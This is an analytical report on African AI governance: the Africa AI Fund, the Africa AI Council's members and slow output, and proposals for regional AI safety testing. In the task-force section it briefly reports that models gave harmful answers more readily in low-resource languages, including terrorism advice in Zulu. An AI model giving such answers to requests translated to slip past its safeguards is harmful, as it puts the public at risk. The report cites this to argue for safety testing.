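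In October UNDP traced the initiative to the Nairobi forum and the bank's own research on productivity, and did not mention the Kigali declaration or the Africa AI Fund. There is no good reason to treat the $10 billion as a first instalment of the $60 billion, although their purposes overlap.

### Adesina's proposal

In November 2026, Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, proposed another fund, the $10 billion Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund. It would anchor a wider $50 billion plan, according to *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026). An anchor investor usually commits money early to give others the confidence to join.

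It is unclear whether Adesina linked his proposal to the Kigali summit. He no longer runs the bank, so he would have to persuade others to provide the money. Still, he knows African development finance as well as almost anyone, and he would have had less reason to propose a large new AI fund if the Kigali fund had been operating.

### Arguments for and against the target

Timothy Laku, a digital strategist who defended the summit in CIO Africa's *Why GAISAfrica2025 Was Africa’s AI Inflection Point* (2025), argued that Africa had built large shared financing bodies before, citing the African Development Fund. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the Africa AI Fund is impossible. But the African Development Fund is part of the African Development Bank Group, with staff and established ways of lending, and the Africa AI Fund has no comparable institution behind it.

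A better argument for the large number is that lenders and equipment suppliers can see from it how much demand African governments expect, and it could give them a common aim. UNDP made a similar argument for its own initiative, writing that governments, development lenders and private investors already have money for energy, data and skills, but that it "needs a shared focus". A big fund could also combine many small projects into deals large enough to interest international investors. Akogo, the Ghanaian founder, told African Business that African deals tend to be small by global standards, which he thought made the continent less competitive.

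The Fund depends on investors believing the $60 billion figure, and the signatories gave them little reason to. They did not agree on a formula for contributions, a timetable or rules for audits. Each government can therefore wait for the others to pay first, and nobody can hold the Fund to a deadline. A foundation is also unlikely to give a large sum to a body whose accounts nobody has to check. News Ghana called for public disclosure of investments and outside audits insulated from national politics, noting that several signatories rank among the most corruption-prone countries in the world. The article contains errors, but its argument here is persuasive because the declaration does lack these rules.

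The size of the target also made the fund harder to start. A government that offered $20 million would be a leading contributor to a $200 million fund but a negligible one to a $60 billion fund. The signatories could have started with a smaller first round and raised more once it had paid for something useful.

Governments may be able to remove some of the obstacles without a fund. According to allAfrica, Kate Kallot, who runs the Nairobi data company Amini, complained at the summit that importing computing equipment into Africa costs more than buying it in the United States. If import duties are part of the reason, governments could lower them.

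## What is the Africa AI Council, and what has it done?

The Africa AI Council is a group of 15 ministers, executives and experts who advise African governments on AI. Unlike the Africa AI Fund and the African AI Scientific Panel, the Council exists. It has six working groups and a two-year action plan. Its main job is to make recommendations, but as of early December 2026 it appears to have published none.

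### How Smart Africa created it

Smart Africa announced the Council on 4 February 2025 at a meeting on AI in Rabat, Morocco, two months before governments signed the declaration. *Smart Africa Forms AI Council to Shape Africa's AI Future* (Benamara, 2025) reported that the alliance would present all 15 members at the Kigali summit, after consultations in Paris and Barcelona.

The Smart Africa Steering Committee approved the Council on 3 April, the first day of the summit, according to *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council* (Njoya, 2025). Governments endorsed it in the declaration the next day, but there were still no members to present. The committee asked Smart Africa's staff to consult member states and bring a plan for running the Council to the Transform Africa Summit, scheduled for July in Kigali according to CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council*. Some news reports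 described the Council as further along than it was, including *Global AI Summit on Africa Concludes by Launching Africa’s AI Council*, from Ethiopia's state news agency, ENA.

iAfrica reported that Smart Africa then invited nominations for the Council and its working groups until 12 September 2025. Smart Africa named the members in November, seven months later than planned, around the time of the Transform Africa Summit, which had moved to Conakry.

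The open call may explain much of the delay. It drew more than 400 applications from people of 57 nationalities, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a press release from Smart Africa. The AU has only 55 member states, so at least two of those nationalities must have been from outside Africa. Smart Africa, the African Union Commission and the International Telecommunication Union made the selection together. In Algerian Radio's *Zerrouki Appointed Member of the African Artificial Intelligence Council* (2026), Algeria's telecommunications ministry put the number of candidates at 226, including 54 ministers, which may have been a shortlist.

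Sources also give different founding dates for the Council. Zhakata's *Minister joins Africa Artificial Intelligence powerhouse* gives 5 January 2026, but Smart Africa had published the full list of members seven weeks earlier.

### Mandate and powers

Smart Africa describes the Council's mandate as providing "strategic, actionable recommendations". In its call for nominations, it also expected this advisory body to steer AI strategies across the continent, influence policy and mobilise investment. The Council does not seem to have any power to make rules, spend public money or approve projects, so it has to rely on persuasion, and governments can ignore its advice.

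The Council is also outside the AU, working under the Smart Africa Steering Committee. The African Union Commission co-chairs that committee, so the AU has some influence over the Council. But Smart Africa has fewer members than the AU. Its board included 42 African heads of state in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Major AI, DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled* (2025), while 52 states had signed the declaration. So at least ten of the governments that had endorsed the Council had no seat on Smart Africa's board.

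Smart Africa does not appear to have published terms of reference, a budget or the length of members' terms. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, May 2025) noted that little information about the Council was available, and this is still largely true. Akua Gyekye, the member from Microsoft, said she was proud to join the "first cohort" (Tech and Biz, *Microsoft’s Akua Gyekye Elected to Inaugural Africa AI Council*), which suggests that others will eventually replace the current members. It is unclear whether a minister who leaves office keeps the seat or passes it to a successor.

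Benamara reported that Qhala, the technology company that worked on the declaration, raised money from the Gates Foundation to help Smart Africa write the Council's strategic plan. Qhala and C4IR Rwanda were to help set up the secretariat, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, later joined them. None of this shows who pays for the Council now.

No published document seems to give the Council authority over the Africa AI Fund. The Council's closest link to the Fund is its working group on investment, which covers venture capital, development finance and partnerships between governments and companies. The Steering Committee listed computing, data, skills, uses of AI and governance when it approved the Council, but not investment. Smart Africa had added investment by the time it called for nominations, perhaps because governments had announced the Fund in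 between. The working group could draft the rules the Fund lacks, though governments would still have to adopt them and find the money.

### The members

The seven ministers are Sid Ali Zerrouki (Algeria), Boukar Michel (Chad), William Kabogo (Kenya), Bosun Tijani (Nigeria), Paula Ingabire (Rwanda), Cina Lawson (Togo) and Tatenda Mavetera (Zimbabwe). All are responsible for telecommunications or digital policy, and they come from all five AU regions. South Africa and Egypt, two of the continent's largest technology markets, have no minister on the Council.

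The other eight members are independent, which here means only that they do not represent governments.

| Independent member | Position | Type of organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Paulin Basinga | Director for Africa, Gates Foundation | Foundation |
| Karim Beguir | Founder and chief executive, InstaDeep | AI company |
| Chenai Chair | Director, Masakhane African Languages Hub | Language technology group |
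| Akua Gyekye | Head of government affairs for Africa, Microsoft | Technology company |
| Vukosi Marivate | Chair of data science, University of Pretoria | University |
| Walid Naffati | Chief executive and editor-in-chief, Tunisie Haut Débit | Media company |
| Alex Okosi | Managing director for sub-Saharan Africa, Google | Technology company |
| Yasser Shaker | Chief executive, Orange Middle East and Africa | Telecoms company |

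Four of the eight work for technology or telecoms companies. Marivate also co-founded Lelapa AI, a South African AI company, and the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual gathering of African researchers. No member comes from a trade union or a consumer group.

At the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Norway in 2025, Neema Iyer, who founded the Ugandan technology organisation Pollicy, said that civil society should track who funds AI in Africa and how technology giants shape the continent's agenda (IGF transcript, *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*, 2025). She also asked who was missing when governments met to discuss AI, and named women's rights organisations, trade unions, journalists and researchers. Smart Africa had not yet chosen the Council's members and Iyer was not discussing them, but her concern applies quite well to the Council.

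The Council will probably have to advise on how much computing capacity African governments should build themselves and how much they should rent from companies such as Google and Microsoft. It may also have to define what counts as an African supplier for "Africa-first" procurement. Gyekye and Okosi could give honest advice on both questions, but their employers have money at stake. Smart Africa does not seem to have published any rules on when members must declare an interest or withdraw from a discussion.

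The Gates Foundation, by contrast, has no products to sell. But it paid for early work on the Council's strategy, funds the scaling hubs in Rwanda and Senegal, and now has a seat on the Council. Etyang reported that Basinga had spoken for the foundation when Qhala presented the declaration. Others may be reluctant to disagree with a member whose employer funds so much of the work.

Lacina Koné, the head of Smart Africa, argued for involving companies at the same forum. He pointed out that private companies had built the leading American, French and Chinese models, and said African governments should create good conditions for private investment and combine it with public money. He also mentioned the mobile network operators that own data centres in Africa. Shaker runs the African business of one such operator. Unlike most ministers, executives like Shaker know what it costs to build and power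 a data centre.

Koné also wanted Africans to train AI on the continent's more than 2,000 languages, because he feared cultural bias if others did it. Chair and Marivate have experience with African languages, so the Council also has useful expertise from outside the large companies.

Both arguments are persuasive, but Smart Africa could have obtained most of the companies' expertise by inviting them into the working groups, without giving them half of the independent seats.

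### Meetings and output

The Council held at least three meetings in its first year:

- **24 January 2026, by video.** Members discussed a roadmap and a schedule of meetings, and considered creating working groups. Algérie Presse Service's *Zerrouki appointed member of Africa AI Council* (2026) dates this inaugural meeting.
- **Early March 2026, Barcelona.** Members met in person for the first time, alongside the telecoms industry's Mobile World Congress.
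- **July 2026, Geneva.** Members adopted the roadmap and an action plan for two years, and set up six committees, according to Algerian Radio's *Zerrouki Participates in Geneva in the Second Meeting* (2026).

The Algerian ministry called Geneva the second meeting, presumably because it counted only in-person meetings. It also called it "the actual launch of the council's work", although Smart Africa had announced the Council 17 months earlier.

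The six committees appear to be the working groups for which Smart Africa sought nominations in 2025. They cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance, which match most of the declaration's commitments. The ministry says their task is to implement the pillars of the African AI strategy. That would be difficult for an advisory body with no known budget, so they will probably suggest how governments could implement the strategy.

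Reports of the meetings contain few specifics. Wolfenden (2026), in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting*, listed the outcomes from Barcelona as progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but did not mention any policy that the members had agreed on or any government that had promised to adopt one. The roadmap and action plan do not seem to be public.

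In February 2025, Qhala was already working on an AI governance toolkit, an index of countries' readiness in AI talent and a framework for a pan-African research centre. It expected all three to be useful to the Council, but there is no sign that the Council has issued any of them.

The lack of recommendations is partly understandable, since the committees had been in place for only five months by December 2026. The members may also have given private advice that the seven ministers could use at home. But private advice does little for the other governments that endorsed the Council, and outsiders cannot check whether it favours particular companies.

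On 1 December 2026 Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance (DIAL), an international organisation that works on digital policy, launched the AI Leaders Collective to support the working groups. According to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026), each "sprint" is meant to be a short period of work on a single question from a working group. Officials, researchers, company staff and others with relevant experience share what has worked elsewhere, what has failed and why.

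This method is promising because a narrow question is easier to answer than a general request for advice on data or talent. The two organisations have also spent six years working together on a network in which African officials exchange lessons on data policy. But they have not announced when the first sprints will take place or how they will choose participants. Africapreneurs expects the results to be easier to track than broad declarations, though this will be true only if the Collective publishes the results.

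### The proposal for an AI safety task force

A month after the Kigali summit, Wiaterek and colleagues proposed that the Council take on AI safety and security. By safety they meant preventing harm from AI systems in general. Security, in their use, was mainly about attacks and deliberate misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or terrorism. Their plan, published by the Brookings Institution, had three stages:

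1. The Council would immediately bring together existing African experts in a temporary working group. They would draft a common African position on AI risks, advise the Council and represent it abroad.
2. The Council would then call for a permanent regional task force, which would assess risks in African conditions and check that AI models in use met safety standards.
3. As countries built their own safety bodies, the task force would gradually become a forum where they could share methods and findings.

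The main arguments for a regional body were speed and cost. Recommended timetables for building national AI governance were a year or two long, and many countries lacked the staff to move faster. A shared team could start sooner and build on existing African groups, including the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute, which the proposal named.

Language is another good reason to share the work. Wiaterek and colleagues noted that models made more false claims in African languages than in English, and that it was easier to get harmful answers from them in languages with little training data. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. Newer models may behave better, but somebody has to test them to find out. A test in Swahili or Hausa would be useful to every country where people speak the language, so there is little point in each government paying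 for its own.

The proposal somewhat overstated Africa's isolation. It described Africa as excluded from discussions at the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that work on testing advanced AI, but Kenya had joined as a founding member in 2024. Kenya's minister now sits on the Council and could share what his government learns from the network.

Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. The Council cannot order a foreign company to fix a model or keep it off the market, and neither could a task force under it. The task force's findings would matter only if national regulators acted on them or governments refused to buy systems that failed the tests.

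The Council does not appear to have taken up the proposal. None of its six working groups is devoted to safety or security, and there is no sign of a task force. The governance group deals with regulation, standards and ethics, so it could discuss safety, but that is much less than Wiaterek and colleagues wanted. They had expected the Council to avoid regulation-heavy positions because of its emphasis on innovation.

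Others have started to build this capacity outside the Council. The Global Center on AI Governance and the University of Cape Town have a multi-year grant from Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry to set up an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. The hub could do much of the research that the proposal described, but it would depend on foreign funding and has no formal route to African ministers comparable to the Council's.

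### The Africa Public Interest AI Council

A separate group with a similar name, the Africa Public Interest AI Council, appeared in October 2026. It is also advisory, and will examine how AI policies affect public participation, democratic processes and the representation of African cultures, according to Whitehead (2026) in *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI’s Impact on Democracy in Africa*. Njaaga, in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, adds that it will also advise governments on local languages and data ownership.

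Civil society groups had asked for more public participation before. CIPESA (2025), which works on digital policy in East and Southern Africa, joined Pollicy, Mozilla and others in calling on African leaders and the organisers of the Kigali summit to provide decent AI jobs, a meaningful role for the public in governing AI, and resources for developing it inclusively. Smart Africa let members of civil society apply to its own council, but this helps only the few who get a seat and does not give farmers, patients or workers a way to comment on a policy that will affect them.

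The newer council could look for such gaps in AI policies, including any that Smart Africa's council recommends. Governments may be less likely to listen to it than to Smart Africa's council, because that council includes seven ministers who can take its advice directly to their cabinets. Kenya's 2027 election will be an early chance for the newer council to study how AI affects a vote.
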